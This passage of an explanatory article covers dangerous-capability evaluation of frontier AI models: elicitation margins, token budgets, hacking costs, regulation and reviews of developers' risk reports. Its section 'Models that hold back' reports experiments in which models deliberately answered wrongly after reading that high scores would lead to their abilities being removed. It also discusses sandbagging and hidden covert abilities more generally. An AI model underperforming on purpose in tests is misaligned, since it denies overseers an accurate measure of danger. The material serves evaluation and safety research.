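| Spurious: an easy fix would work on nearly any task | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Repairs the fault and reruns or continues the task, or counts it as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix it on practice tasks, then accepts any failures in the final test |
| Trade-off: a fix for this task could hurt others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repairs it in the final test, or fixes it on practice tasks and accepts what remains |

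Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate a model's ability, because an agent stopped by a formatting bug at step two might have failed at step five for a real reason. Repairing the bug and letting the agent continue avoids this problem. METR also wants evaluators to look for signs that a model has memorised solutions, but to discard a high score only if they have specific evidence. It also wants them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, a claim that another team can later test. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, or confirmed that the kinds of failure behave as it expects.

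AISI instead starts from what particular attackers could do, which depends partly on how much money they have. It reports that hacking runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Its partner Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run, a task that the model solves 5% of the time costs about $200 per success, so a low success rate doesn't rule out a threat from attackers who can afford $200. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, recommends looking at scores at large budgets, which indicate what well-funded attackers could achieve, as well as at small budgets, which indicate how widely available an ability is.

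An attacker's skill is harder to quantify. In tests on two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. But several companies that tried Mythos or GPT-5.5 in their own work found that the models did best when used by experienced security researchers. Palo Alto Networks told Axios that about 30% of the findings were false, although the rate fell as the company taught the models about the software they were searching. Its chief product officer, Lee Klarich, expects attackers to find this easier because they already know how to exploit software. That is plausible for professional criminals but not for novices, so an evaluator may need a separate estimate of p for each kind of attacker.

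Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* addresses the prior question of when a test can put an upper limit on danger at all. For misuse by people, it compares the testers' labour and skill with those of the people who might misuse the model. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and expertise than all the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, so its best result is a reasonable bound on theirs. But it has far less labour and expertise than the worldwide community of people who build and publish scaffolds. Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests whenever scaffolds improve, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer can respond. For a model with downloadable weights, the margin has to cover all future scaffolds from the start.

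Relying on the best score can overestimate capability, because a leak or a lenient scorer also produces high scores. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count both overestimates and missed dangers as evaluation failures. They argue that outside evaluators would make fewer errors of both kinds if developers gave them more time, more information and deeper access to the model. With more time, for example, an evaluator can rerun a test that gave a surprising result. They have not measured how much these changes would help.

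An evaluator can combine these positions by choosing a specific attacker, taking the best score that attacker could reach that also holds up under the negative controls, and adding a margin for possible gains from later scaffolds.

### How large the margin should be

AISI's elicitation protocol uses an estimate from a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues that elicitation can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If developers increase training compute fourfold each year, that equals about 14 to 26 months of compute growth. The estimate is based on much older models, and the gains from separate techniques can't simply be added together.

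A more recent AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, estimates how the token budget affects a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, meaning the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier found that horizons at the smaller budget double every 4.7 months. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so the smaller budget made the models look about 13 months less advanced.

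Over the past year, horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a margin that was right for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

The gains differ so much between subjects that no single margin would suit them all. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models more tokens than evaluators typically allow on five tests:

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
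|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the typical budgets were already large. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at the limit. Large typical budgets don't explain the result on HealthBench, where a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

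Feedback also affects the margin. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it did not.

If scores rise steadily with the token budget, an evaluator can extrapolate to the budget an attacker might use. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross some thresholds. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling, so the model might reach about 35% with 100 million tokens. The extrapolation fails if scores level off, and AISI notes that results from METR suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

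A single test can underestimate a model's capability in one way and overestimate it in another. When AISI first tested Mythos on its simulated networks, the model's performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, so the result understated what it could achieve with a larger budget. But the networks were easier to attack than real ones because they lacked some of the same protections. The estimate also soon went out of date, because AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos that, in three of ten attempts, completed a simulated network no model had completed before. A developer that updates a model under the same name may therefore need to test it again.

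Regulators who rely on academic papers need an even wider margin. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models and found that the typical paper used models well behind the best available at the time. The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests. The median lag was about a third of the overall figure among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested models with a score on the study's capability index. Among papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on.

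Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small weaknesses in a test can compound. If nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance and their effects multiply, 63% remains; at 90% each, 39% remains. These figures illustrate the risk but are not estimates of the actual loss, because in practice the settings interact and one can partly make up for another.

### Models that hold back

A margin based on past elicitation gaps is valid only if the model is trying to do well. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, breaks that assumption. Evaluation awareness might break it too, because a model that recognises it is being tested could behave differently than in ordinary use.

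In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) measured how far a test's surroundings can lower a score. The models worked in a folder that contained a document about the consequences of the test. One version warned that a high score would lead the developer to remove the model's abilities. GPT-4o mini answered 97.8% of arithmetic questions correctly with or without a simple warning, but its accuracy fell to 4.0% after another model rewrote the warning up to ten times to make it more persuasive. The effect depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped from 99.8% to 26.5% on arithmetic but only from 87.2% to 86.6% on writing code.

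These results come from older models given a document designed to lower their scores, so they don't show how often models sandbag without such pressure. Chaudhary also argues that the models chose wrong answers through explicit reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with the reasoning from an ordinary run restored the correct answer in 99.3% of cases, but this is weak evidence because the ordinary reasoning had led to the correct answer and probably contained it.

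Redwood Research points out that if a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its results may look odd next to its other scores and those of earlier models. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the behavior. Odd results are harder to spot for unfamiliar abilities, because nobody knows what score to expect.

Fine-tuning recovered most hidden abilities in the experiments with password-locked models, but it works less reliably if a model underperforms only on the task that matters. Suppose a developer trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on just one of the test tasks, the training may not change that behaviour.

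Sandbagging increases p directly, and a wider margin on the score does little to offset this. If evaluators see a 3% chance that ordinary error hides a dangerous ability and an independent 4% chance that the model is hiding one, p is 1 − 0.97 × 0.96, or about 7%. Neither risk alone would justify a restriction at a 5% cut-off, but together they do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limits of its argument about misaligned models that the models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common.

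### What companies and regulators require

Developers' published safety policies rarely contain the numbers needed for a decision rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so outsiders can't tell what probability of danger would lead a company to act. The study recommends building safety margins into thresholds because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. It graded only written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

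The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about elicitation. It asks signatories to use state-of-the-art methods, guard against sandbagging, and match the elicitation that misusers could realistically achieve. This is close to AISI's approach. The code is vaguer about outside evaluators, who should get "appropriate" access to the model, information and time. To make this concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from sending prompts and reading the answers to full access to the model's internals. They note that AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

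California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and a vague policy is presumably harder to violate than a precise one.

Outside reviews offer some check on how a company applies its policy. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

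METR then published two reviews of the August report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument from limited ability is only as good as the elicitation behind it, and it weakens as models and scaffolds improve. The review was also fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

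Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. But if missing a crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should treat the threshold as crossed once the probability passes 5%, and "plausible" could easily mean a probability above 5%.
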